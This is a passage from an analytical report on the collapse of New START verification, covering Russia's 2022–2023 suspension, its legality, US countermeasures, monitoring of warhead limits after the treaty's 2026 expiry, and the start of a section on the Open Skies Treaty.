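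Russia called off the New START meeting on 28 November, a day before it was due to start, according to Bugos's *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (2022). *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* dates the decision to four days before the session. Ryabkov gave technical reasons, including a claim that the United States was not fully carrying out the treaty, and political ones, including the war. He said the decision came from "the political level". At first he insisted that Russia had only postponed the meeting, but he later said, "It's just been canceled," according to the Arms Control Association.

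Russia also complained about the agenda. The U.S. State Department replied that every topic Russia had asked for was on it.

The cancellation makes it hard to accept Russia's August explanation as complete. In August, Russia said it wanted to solve the travel problems so that inspections could resume, but in November it turned down a meeting in a third country where the two sides could have worked on them. By then its reasons were much broader. In mid-November, Ryabkov was still willing to meet the Americans if they discussed only strategic stability, but by early December Lavrov, the foreign minister, was saying that nobody could discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in Ukraine.

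The treaty required the commission to meet within 45 days of the requested date. Counted from 29 November, that period ended on 13 January 2023. On 31 January, the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty in two ways, by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting.

Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections, the department could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit all year, but it did not accuse Russia of exceeding it. The department found that the two violations did not threaten American national security, and a senior official described them as "easily remedied".

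Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, replied that the United States was entirely responsible. He said arms control could not progress until Washington reconsidered its policy of "inflicting strategic defeat on Russia".

In response to the finding, four Republicans in Congress accused the Biden administration of being naive in extending the treaty in 2021. Three Democratic senators who had supported arms control with Russia warned that Russia's compliance with New START would be critical when the Senate considered any future treaty with Moscow.

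### How the pause made refusal easier

Because inspections had already been paused for two years by early 2022, Russia could keep American inspectors out by not agreeing to a restart. Had the visits still been going on, it would have had to turn a team away. The United States had to ask for inspections to resume, and Russia could then present that request as the provocation. Restarting also came to depend on agreements about issues such as health rules, air routes and transit visas, between governments that were barely speaking.

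The treaty's notifications and data exchanges continued while inspections were halted. The two countries had exchanged 24,296 notifications by 18 August 2022, ten days after Russia closed its bases to inspection, and 25,449 by 1 February 2023. That is roughly seven a day during the war. Both sides also made their scheduled data exchange in September 2022. The routines that were still running when the war began lasted until Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023, but inspections never restarted.

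However, inspections, unlike notifications, put foreign officers on military bases, so Russia might have stopped them first even without a pandemic. The closure of European airspace would have disrupted its inspectors' travel in any case. The routines that continued through the pandemic also lasted only about a year after the invasion. The comparison suggests that the pause made inspections easier to end, but it doesn't show how long they would have lasted without it.

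Stefanovich observed that both governments had managed without inspections since spring 2020 and were fairly satisfied with notifications and their own satellites. He thought that might change once each side had new weapons that the other wanted to see.

Gottemoeller provides the best evidence that the pause itself did not prevent inspections from resuming. By her account, they were ready to resume in 2023. Both countries still had experienced inspectors, and technical teams were due to meet in autumn 2022, apparently at the Cairo session, to plan the restart. Then Putin ordered contact to stop. Gottemoeller was writing in December 2025 to persuade both governments to resume inspections before the treaty expired, so she had a reason to emphasise how easy it would be. But PBS reported that American officials had also been fairly hopeful for much of 2022, which supports her account.

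The skills and procedures had survived the pause, so inspectors could probably have returned to work within months if Russia's leaders had wanted them back. But the pause had made it politically easier for Russia to refuse, at a time when it was looking for ways to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine.

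## Russia's suspension of the treaty in 2023

On 21 February 2023, three weeks after the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START, Putin announced in his annual address to parliament that Russia was suspending its participation. He stressed that it was not withdrawing. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* records that the Foreign Ministry had declared Russia's "unwavering commitment" to the treaty less than two weeks before the announcement.

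Both houses of parliament approved a law on the suspension the next day. Putin signed it on 28 February, and Russia delivered a formal note to the US Embassy in Moscow the same day, TASS reported. Under the law, the president decides whether to resume participation, according to Interfax's *Putin signs law suspending Russia's participation in New START (Part 2)*.

### The reasons Russia gave

In early February, NATO had called on Russia to return to the treaty and admit inspectors. In his speech, Putin described this as a "theatre of the absurd" and gave four main reasons for refusing (Kremlin, 2023). The Russian Foreign Ministry expanded on them in a statement the same day.

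Putin repeatedly raised American aims in Ukraine. He said the United States and NATO openly wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, yet expected to inspect its nuclear sites as if nothing had happened. The foreign ministry made this a legal argument, saying that American policy contradicted the treaty's preamble, which commits the parties to mutual trust and "indivisible security", broadly the idea that neither should make itself safer at the other's expense.

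Putin also accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russia's long-range bomber bases. Drones had struck one of them, Engels on the Volga, in December 2022. Putin said NATO specialists had equipped and updated the drones used in such attacks, and that asking for inspections in those conditions "simply sounds insane".

Putin argued in the speech that by joining the American demand in its statement, NATO had in effect claimed to be a participant in the treaty, so Russia had to take British and French nuclear weapons into account. Soviet negotiators had made similar demands since 1968 but settled each time for a deal with the United States alone, according to Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute in Geneva, in RFE/RL's *'It Could Be Worse'*.

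Putin's weakest complaint was that access was unequal. He said the United States had ignored Russia's repeated applications to inspect American sites or had rejected them on formal pretexts. But Russia had not announced an inspection team since 25 February 2020, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), and New START required only a notice, not an application. Putin may have meant requests for visas or flight routes, which would match the ministry's more careful claim that Western restrictions had "curtailed" Russia's ability to inspect on equal terms. The speech gave Podvig the impression that Russia's leaders had a "profoundly wrong" understanding of how the inspections worked.

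The ministry also raised two older complaints, one about American missile defences and the other about more than 100 launchers and bombers that the United States had stopped counting after converting or renaming them.

### Conditions for a return

Putin and the ministry set different conditions. Putin said Russia would not discuss returning until it knew how to account for the British and French arsenals. The ministry said Russia could reverse the decision if Washington showed "political will" and made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation". The Arms Control Association took the two conditions together to mean that the United States would have to cut off support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks.

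Neither text specified how much de-escalation would be enough, so the United States could not have met the conditions and then held Russia to its side of the bargain.

### What stopped and what continued

Inspections and commission meetings had already stopped in practice, but the suspension also ended the routines that had survived the first year of the war:

- Russia stopped sending the treaty's notifications on 28 February, the day it delivered its formal note.
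- It did not provide the data update due at the end of March.
- It refused an emergency session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which the United States proposed in March.
- The exchange of telemetry lapsed, because the two countries had to agree each year, through the commission, on how many launches to cover.
- Inspections stayed suspended, now under a claim that covered the whole treaty instead of the temporary exemption of August 2022.

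Russia promised to respect the central limits until the treaty expired. It also said it would keep giving notice of long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, which helps prevent either country from mistaking a test for an attack. Neither commitment required Russia to disclose where its weapons were based or to let anyone count them. On 1 March, Ryabkov said Russia might still exchange other information about nuclear forces (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but the treaty's data exchanges and notifications did not resume.

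### Was the suspension legal?

New START allows a party to withdraw if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. According to *Implications of the New START Suspension*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the party has to explain those events to the other side, and the treaty ends three months after the notice arrives. The treaty has no clause on suspension.

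Russia therefore relied on the general law of treaties, which the 1969 Vienna Convention sets out. Russia is a full party to the convention, while the United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, as Chatham House's *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech* (2023) notes. But much of the convention reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

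Under the convention, states can suspend a treaty if its terms allow it or if all the parties consent, as the law blog Opinio Juris explained in *Russia “Suspends” Participation in Conventional Forces Treaty* (2007), when Russia suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Neither condition held for New START. A state can also suspend a treaty if another party has committed a "material breach" or if circumstances have fundamentally changed. The Russian ministry claimed both grounds.

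The convention sets a high bar for changed circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis for the parties' consent, and the change must be one they did not foresee. It must also radically transform the obligations that remain. The ministry addressed the question of consent by arguing that nobody would have signed New START without the principles in its preamble. Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who both worked on the treaty for the United States, replied that American aid to Ukraine neither affected the basis of the obligations nor transformed them, according to Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*

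Russia's best reply is probably that hosting military inspectors is a much heavier obligation when their government is arming an enemy that attacks the same bases. But the convention also bars a state from invoking a change caused by its own breach of an international obligation to the other party. Russia mainly invoked the war, which the United States and most other governments hold that it started in breach of the UN Charter.

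The claim of a material breach depends more on the facts. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and the ministry's statement closely follows that wording. If the United States had exceeded the limit of 800 launchers and bombers by about 100, Russia would have had a serious case. However, Russia had known about the disputed conversions since at least 2018 and still extended the treaty in 2021. A state can lose its right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and still agrees that the treaty continues in operation. Russia might reply that it kept protesting and extended the treaty in the hope of settling the matter.

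The U.S. State Department denied any breach. It also said the two governments had already agreed on extra voluntary measures to address Russia's concerns about the converted submarine tubes, and that Russian inspectors could have used these measures on their next visit. On 14 March 2023 it told Russia in a diplomatic note that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty.

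The American legal case looks stronger on both grounds, but it had little practical effect. Russia refused to attend the consultative commission, and no court had the power to rule. The United States had also refused to recognise Russia's 2007 suspension of the conventional forces treaty, and as Chatham House points out, that refusal did not materially change what Russia did.

The convention's rules also set no maximum length for a one-sided suspension. The lawyers who drafted them thought of suspension as an exceptional and temporary step that would preserve a treaty until the parties resumed it, according to the Fordham International Law Journal's *Treaties in Limbo*. New START stayed formally in force for almost three more years without its main checks.

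### The American countermeasures

The American legal position was awkward because, if the suspension was invalid, the treaty still bound the United States too, and it would have had to keep sending Russia data without receiving any. But accepting the suspension would have meant giving up its claim that Russia was breaking the treaty. The United States avoided both outcomes by describing its response as countermeasures, which had to be proportionate and intended to bring Russia back into compliance. It notified Russia of them in advance and offered to reverse them if Russia complied again.

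The United States first withheld its data update, on 30 March, after confirming that Russia would not send its own. In May it still published its totals of 662 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,419 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers. Russia would normally have received far more, including detailed data on individual facilities and forces.

On 1 June the United States stopped sending the treaty's notifications. It had continued to send them for three months after Russia stopped, so Russia received updates on American missiles and launchers during that time without providing any about its own. The United States kept sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement and notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement.

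On the same day, the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refused pending visa applications, and cancelled the standing clearances for Russian inspection aircraft.

The fourth measure was to withhold telemetry. The U.S. State Department acknowledged that the treaty did not require the United States to share telemetry without an agreement in the commission, so it had little need to justify withholding it as a countermeasure.

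Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, said the June measures would help ensure that Russia did not "receive benefits from a treaty they refuse to abide by". The measures achieved that, but they were less likely to bring Russia back into compliance, because they withdrew benefits it had shown little sign of wanting. Russia had not tried to inspect an American base for more than three years, and it could still see the American totals, which were public.

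The visa measure also weakened the US argument that nothing stopped Russian inspectors from travelling. The United States could have restored the visas and clearances fairly quickly, so they were not a serious obstacle to a deal. But each government could now point to something the other was withholding and had a reason to wait for the other to move first.

### Leverage or fear?

Russia may have been using inspections as leverage with the United States over Ukraine, in which case it might readmit inspectors in return for concessions on something else. Or it may have come to see inspectors at nuclear bases as a wartime danger, in which case it would want better protection for its bases, or an end to the war, before readmitting them.

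The ministry's conditions favour the leverage explanation because they concerned American policy in general, not the safety of any base. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear policy analyst Heather Williams wrote on the day of the speech that Russia had probably tried and failed to use New START to make the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Parsie argues that Russia sought this kind of leverage when it suspended the treaty instead of leaving it. Because the treaty was preserved, Russia could still offer to comply with it in exchange for American concessions.

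Russia closed its bases to inspection in August 2022 and cancelled the Cairo meeting in November, before the first reported drone strikes on Engels in December. The strikes could have hardened Russia's position, but they can't explain how it began. The Cairo meeting also would not have exposed any Russian base.

On the other hand, New START gave Russia little leverage. The United States had already managed without inspections for almost three years and did not consider its security threatened. Russia also never clearly said what it wanted in exchange for returning, which is odd if it was trying to bargain.

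Russia's fear of inspectors had some basis. Bombers covered by New START were attacking Ukraine, Ukraine was attacking their bases, and the United States was giving Ukraine intelligence. Coe and Vaynman's model would predict more resistance to inspectors in these conditions, because what inspectors learned about a base had become more useful to an enemy. Putin also objected to inspectors seeing Russia's newest missiles, some of which he had put on duty a week before the speech.

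*Whither New START*, a paper by the American nuclear-risk non-profit NTI, interprets the Russian statements as a claim that inspectors could gather intelligence for Ukrainian attacks. That is a reasonable inference, but neither Putin nor the ministry quite said so. Putin called the request for inspections insane and the ministry called it cynical, which suggests at least as much indignation as fear.

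It is also unclear how much inspectors could have added to what the United States already knew. Podvig said both countries knew the sites very well after decades of inspections and had "no secrets" about them. Satellites can photograph bombers parked outdoors, and inspectors travelled under escort without their own phones or cameras. Inspectors might still have noticed new shelters or air defences, but Russia could have dealt with that risk by exempting the bases under attack. Stefanovich, the Moscow researcher, thought that the Engels strikes went against the spirit of the treaty but that the two countries could have tried to resolve the problem within it, according to Eurasia Review's *Russia Suspends Its Activities Relating To New START Treaty*.

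Russia may have stopped some notifications because it feared attacks on its bases, since a message that bombers had moved could help somebody plan an attack. That fear doesn't explain why Russia refused to attend the commission, or why it closed distant missile and submarine bases to inspectors along with the bomber bases.

Podvig's account suggests that Russia's leaders simply did not want to deal with the United States while relations were so bad. As far as he knew, the delegates to the Cairo meeting had already packed when the matter reached senior leaders, who asked why they should talk to the Americans at all in such a situation. Andrey Baklitskiy, another arms control researcher, likewise called the suspension "a political decision" that Russia took because relations were bad. This explanation accounts for the vague conditions and the refusal to meet better than either leverage or fear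 does alone. Russian leaders may still have hoped for concessions over Ukraine, and the drone strikes probably made inspections harder for them to accept.

Podvig also thought Russia had not properly considered the harm to itself. Inspections had let it show the United States and other countries that it was keeping its promises. He predicted that without them, Americans would accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit, and Russia would have no convincing way to answer.

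## Nuclear limits without inspectors, 2023 to 2026

Podvig's prediction was nearly right. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department told Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during parts of 2024. The department could not determine whether it had, and Russia had declined to discuss it.

### What satellites could count

After the suspension, American analysts had to judge Russia's compliance almost entirely from a distance. Analysts can use satellite images to count missile silos, mobile launchers in their garrisons, submarines in port and bombers at air bases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors*. A country can hardly hide the construction of many new silos.

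That made New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers fairly easy to monitor. The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers was somewhat harder, because a closed silo looks the same whether or not it holds a missile. The limit of 1,550 warheads was the hardest, because crews can add or remove reentry vehicles under a nose cone without changing how the missile looks from outside. Bomber warheads were easier to count because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, so analysts only had to count the aircraft.

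The State Department said in its report that without Russia's declarations, it had no official total to start from and no figures for inspectors to check. It had also lost the notifications that helped it track changes in the number of deployed warheads. For example, when a missile went into storage or a submarine began a long overhaul, its warheads no longer counted as deployed.

### A margin of one warhead

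Russia's last declared total, for 1 September 2022, was 1,549 warheads. This was so close to the limit that remote monitoring was almost useless for determining whether Russia was complying.

Suppose analysts know that Russia has 300 deployed missiles with several warheads each, but could be wrong about the average load by a tenth of a warhead. Their estimate of the total could then be off by 30 in either direction. If Russia had 1,400 warheads, the estimate would fall between 1,370 and 1,430, and the analysts could be sure it was within the limit. If Russia had 1,549, the estimate would fall between 1,519 and 1,579, and they could not tell whether it was within the limit.

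The United States declared 1,419 warheads in 2023, 131 below the limit. Russian analysts with the same uncertainty could have concluded that the United States was complying.

A country so close to the limit could also exceed it without planning to. For example, a submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, would add 64 warheads to the deployed total when it reloaded after an overhaul. To stay at 1,550, the navy or the missile forces would first have to remove 63 warheads from other missiles. If they did so a month late, the country would be over the limit for that month. Under New START, notifications would have shown the order of events.

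The State Department reached three conclusions about 2024:

- It had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits.
- Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year, and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.
- The department could not determine whether Russia had complied with the warhead limit throughout the year.

It called this "a serious compliance concern" but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

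The first conclusion is believable even without inspectors. To add hundreds of warheads, Russia would have had to open many missiles and move large numbers of reentry vehicles out of storage, and satellites would have had months to detect the traffic. The second is harder to assess. The Federation of American Scientists notes that it rested on national technical means, but in the public version of its report the department gave only two reasons for its doubt: Russia was close to the limit and had failed to provide information. Neither is evidence that Russia exceeded the limit. If the department had better evidence, it kept that evidence in the classified annex.

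The United States raised its concern several times, but Russia did little to address it. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it intended to keep to the limits but would not provide information to support this. An unverified figure would not have proved much, but it would have given American analysts something to compare with their own estimate.

Under a condition the Senate set in 2010, the department had to certify each January that Russia was complying or explain why it could not. Certification is a stricter test than deterring cheating, which is all Coe and Vaynman's model requires. Ten extra warheads would have gained Russia almost nothing, and satellites would probably have detected five hundred. The difficult cases are in between, where the gain might be worthwhile and analysts might miss the extra warheads for a while. Remote monitoring was probably good enough to deter serious cheating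 in 2024, but it was not good enough to certify compliance.

### Putin's offer and the end of the treaty

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, but his offer included no verification. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me".

Accounts differ on whether Trump answered Russia's offer. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that Trump apparently did not respond before the treaty expired. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), writes that Trump "turned down" the offer. Both can be true if the United States never sent a formal reply but made its refusal clear by asking for a different treaty. Putin said on 1 October 2026 that Russia had still received no answer to its proposals, according to Vedomosti's *Путин* (2026).

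There was a reasonable case for refusing. Some Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee had argued in 2023 that unenforceable agreements do nothing for American security. China's arsenal was also growing, and in June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a senior official in the Biden White House, had said the United States might need to deploy more weapons in the coming years.

However, accepting would have disadvantaged the United States very little. Both countries had planned their new weapons assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, and most ways of adding warheads to existing missiles are slow. The Federation of American Scientists estimated how many weapons each country could add.

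| Force | Possible addition | Speed and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Slow, and needs a lot of money and staff |
| American submarine missiles | 800 to 900 in theory, 400 to 500 in practice | Many months, because each submarine has to return to port |
| American bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for weapons stored at bomber bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
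| Russian submarine missiles | 200 to 300 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Fairly quick |

Each country could add weapons fastest to its bombers, whose weapons New START had barely restricted. Other additions would take long enough that the United States could have accepted a one-year extension and used the time to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists considers it very unlikely that either country would load every weapon it could. It worries more that each country will plan for the worst because it knows less about the other.

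The United States may reopen the four launch tubes that its navy disabled on each missile submarine. A law of July 2025 provided $62 million for the work, which is to start after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to take months or years and to meet opposition inside the government. Russia had complained earlier that the United States could reverse these conversions, and it was evidently right, even if the treaty did not require the conversions to be permanent.

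New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators had talked overnight and might agree to keep observing the treaty's limits. Neither president had approved a deal, and Axios did not say whether one would include verification. Two days later, on the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement.

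If the two governments had such an understanding, it did not lead to negotiations. After the six months ended in early August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

That left Lavrov's public promise that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country now declares its numbers to the other, so each has to judge from a distance whether the other is staying within the limits. A mistaken estimate on either side could end the restraint.

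### Calls for talks in 2026

For the rest of the year, officials in both countries spoke in favour of talks but did not begin any. The United States, Russia and China each held a position that at least one of the others would not accept.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control with Chinese participation, and Trump again argued for three-way talks during Xi's state visit in September, as The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026) reported. China refused because its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On the day New START expired, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "for the time-being".

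Russia wanted the United States to change its policy towards Russia first, as Ryabkov said two days before the treaty expired. He repeated this in June, while acknowledging that Washington had signalled some interest in two-way discussions, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Рябков* (2026). He had objected since 2023 to what he called "compartmentalization", meaning picking out the issues that interested the Americans and ignoring those that mattered to Russia.

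Russian officials blamed the United States for the treaty's end. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He apparently meant the reserve warheads that the United States could load onto its missiles. The American plans for submarine tubes make this a fair concern, but Russia has a similar reserve, and Russia had already stopped doing almost everything the treaty required except observing its limits.

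On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said arms control talks with the United States should have begun "yesterday" because they would be long and need experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). But three weeks later, Ryabkov said he saw no basis for resuming them. The two countries' only contact on arms control was occasional meetings between senior officials at multilateral events (Mironov, 2026, *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*).

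The two statements are compatible if Russia wanted to negotiate, but only on an agenda wider than nuclear limits. The Kremlin also risked nothing by calling for talks as long as the United States insisted on including China. Peskov said in October that China was not ready for that format, according to RT's *Песков* (2026).

Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration covers reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the leaders repeated an old formula that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). The declaration does not mention verification, inspections, data exchanges, limits or AI, though Trump said that he and Xi had agreed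 that AI guardrails were good, according to The Korea Times.

Kimball points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had promised more in January 2022, when they said they wanted to work towards disarmament. The five had also held a regular dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results. Trump told the meeting that the three would explore possible arms reductions, but this is not in the text.

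Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it. At a press conference whose transcript Ivanov reprinted in *Владимир Путин*, he said that some agreements were better than none, even if the parties did not fully carry them out. He was speaking about relations with the United States in general, but he took the same approach in his New START offer, asking for a promise without a way to check it.

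The next day, Ryabkov said there were no grounds for expecting a formal arms control dialogue, either with the United States alone or with both the United States and China. He said the summit might bring detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). Kimball reported in December that no negotiations were under way in any format.

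### Cooperative technical means

The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have therefore proposed "cooperative technical means", in which countries would keep watching each other by satellite and would also expose their weapons to each other's satellites at agreed times.

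In *Inspections Without Inspectors*, they suggest keeping New START's limits, resuming data exchanges and notifications, and again forbidding interference with satellites. The two countries could do this through a treaty or an informal arrangement. Each would also take several new steps:

- Crews would open silo doors as a satellite passed over, to show whether there was a missile inside.
- Mobile launchers and bombers would carry markings or codes that satellites could read, so that analysts could tell them apart and avoid counting one twice.
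- Crews would expose the reentry vehicles on a missile during a satellite pass, so that the other side could count them.
- Radar satellites would watch weapons depots for undeclared traffic.

The first two steps would close much of the gap in monitoring launchers. Analysts would know how many silos were loaded and could check each mobile launcher's code against a declared list, much as New START's inspectors compared identification numbers.

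Counting warheads would be harder. According to the proposal, a satellite cannot tell a real reentry vehicle from a decoy, but analysts could still get an upper limit for that missile by counting every object as a warhead. Under New START, every object also counted as a warhead unless the host proved that it was not nuclear.

A more serious weakness is that a satellite sees the missile only briefly, whereas New START's inspectors could follow the front section and search for hidden reentry vehicles. A crew that knew when the satellite was coming could take off the extra warheads and put them back afterwards.

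The monitoring country could reduce this risk by choosing the missile itself and giving little notice. The host would then have to prepare many missiles to be confident of hiding anything, and other satellites might see the activity. These measures would probably expose a large scheme, but a crew that removed one or two reentry vehicles under a shelter might well escape notice. The method therefore would not have settled whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit in 2024.

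*Inspections Without Inspectors* also offers a way to avoid looking under the nose cone. The two countries could agree to count every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, as START I did. Satellites could then verify the warhead total by counting missiles.

The difficulty is choosing how many warheads to count for each missile. If the number is the most the missile can carry, both countries would go far over 1,550 on paper without adding any warheads. The last declared totals, plus the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of what each side could add to its missiles, come to roughly 2,600 to 2,700 warheads for the United States and roughly 2,150 to 2,250 for Russia. The two governments would have to agree on a higher limit, and if it were the same for both, the United States would have to make the larger cuts. If the number is lower than the maximum, either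 country could secretly load more warheads than are counted.

### Would Russia accept it?

The proposal would remove some obstacles that blocked inspections in 2022. Nobody would need a visa or a flight route, and no foreign officer would enter a base. It has a precedent in SALT II, the American-Soviet agreement of 1979, which relied mostly on satellites for verification. The US Senate did not ratify that treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the lack of inspectors did not protect it from an unrelated dispute.

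While the war in Ukraine continues, Russia might fear exposure to satellites more than visits by inspectors. Inspectors report to one government, but anybody with suitable satellite images could see bombers parked in the open. If the rules required Russia to keep its aircraft visible, it might also have to give up shelters that would protect them from drones. However, satellites already photograph these bases, and the two countries could exempt bases under attack or count the aircraft at unannounced times. These changes would weaken verification, but they would affect bombers much more than missiles.

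Military crews would also still have to interrupt their work, open missiles and cover sensitive parts, possibly outdoors.

The strongest reason to doubt the proposal is Russia's conduct since 2023. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, though neither required it to let inspectors in, and refused to attend the consultative commission. The proposal would require Russia to resume sending both and to coordinate satellite passes with the United States. Cooperative technical means could help if Russia mainly objected to foreigners on its bases. But Podvig's account suggests that its leaders did not want to deal with Washington while relations were so bad, which would give them much the same reason to refuse this arrangement.

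## How the United States and Russia left the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty let its members photograph one another's entire territory from unarmed aircraft, whereas New START let inspectors visit only listed military bases. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. Both left before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the invasion did not cause either withdrawal.

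President Dwight Eisenhower proposed such flights in the 1950s. The Soviet Union long regarded verification without disarmament as "legalized espionage", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, and governments signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force in January 2002, after the Russian parliament took nine years to ratify it. The treaty eventually had 34 members, which flew more than 1,500 missions between 2002 and the American departure, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute.

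The treaty was meant to build confidence and set no limits on weapons. Miars and colleagues scored its verification well below New START's.

### Quotas, cameras and certification

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year, and an active quota, the number it may fly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* lists passive quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for larger members such as Germany and Ukraine, and 2 for Portugal. A member's active quota cannot exceed its passive one, and any two members have the right to fly over each other equally often.

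Members negotiate each autumn over who will fly where. The first distribution gave the United States eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and those two countries four over the United States. The Russian ministry said that by 2020 Russia was flying five or six missions a year over the United States. The Americans were flying about twice as many over Russia, alone or with other members.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992), as reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, allows four types of sensor. Their resolution can be no finer than 30 centimetres for still and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a 30-centimetre image is sharp enough to tell a tank from a lorry, but some commercial satellites offer 25-centimetre images. By the end of 2021, members were using only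 the still and video cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

Before a new type of aircraft or sensor can fly, experts from any member may examine it on the ground and in the air and work out the lowest height at which each camera stays within the resolution limit. Every member must approve new technology, so one member can block it. The Russian ministry says that in September 2013 only the American experts refused to certify a Russian aircraft with digital cameras, and that they gave no explanation and agreed eight months later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the United States blocked new Russian cameras again in 2018, then reversed its decision late that year.

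### A flight from notice to photographs

A typical flight goes like this:

1. The observing country gives the host and all other members at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. It lists its personnel and the approximate flight distance, but not the route. The host may insist on supplying the aircraft.
2. When the visitors land in their own aircraft, the host checks that the covers over the sensors are still in place. Crews can remove these only from outside, so nobody can take photographs on the way in. The host may then inspect the aircraft and sensors.
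3. The visitors submit a mission plan with the exact route. They may fly over any part of the country, including airspace closed as hazardous, but may not circle a point. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, which may not put any place off limits.
4. The aircraft takes off at least 24 hours after the visitors submit the plan. The host normally has two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus a monitor at each sensor station. The flight must end within 96 hours of the visitors' arrival.
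5. The crew may not transmit images during the flight. Afterwards it seals the film or tapes in front of both sides, and the host has the right to a full copy.
6. The observing country sends all members a report within seven days of leaving. Any member can then request copies of the images.

The main weakness of this procedure is the 24-hour wait before take-off. BITS (2018), a Berlin research centre, notes that it gives the host time to alert secret sites and cover sensitive equipment. A New START host had only an hour. The longer wait made Open Skies flights poorly suited to finding a few hidden weapons, but a country would struggle to conceal an armoured division or a new airfield in a day.

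### Who needed the flights

Most members had no observation equipment of their own, according to the OSCE, the European security organisation that hosts the treaty's commission. They could borrow an aircraft, join another country's flight or request its images. Two Hamburg researchers warned in a report quoted by The Moscow Times (2021) that most of the United States' European allies also lacked reconnaissance satellites.

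Ukraine used the flights to assess Russian forces near its eastern border, and used them again after its naval confrontation with Russia in the Kerch Strait, according to CSIS's *Storm Clouds Gather Over Open Skies Treaty*. ECFR's *How a US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* notes that smaller states kept flying even after commercial satellite images became cheap in the late 2010s. One likely reason is that the host country could hardly call the pictures fake when its own officials had watched the crew take them. Aircraft can also fly below clouds that would block a satellite's view.

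Treaty members could accept the same photographs and still disagree about what they showed. The Russian ministry said that 19 flights in 2014 had proved there was no Russian build-up on Ukraine's border, while Ukrainian and Western politicians were saying at the time that there was one.

The United States needed the images much less. Graef (2020) argues in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* that the treaty had always mattered more to American diplomacy and alliances than to American intelligence, because US satellites were so good.

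### Kaliningrad

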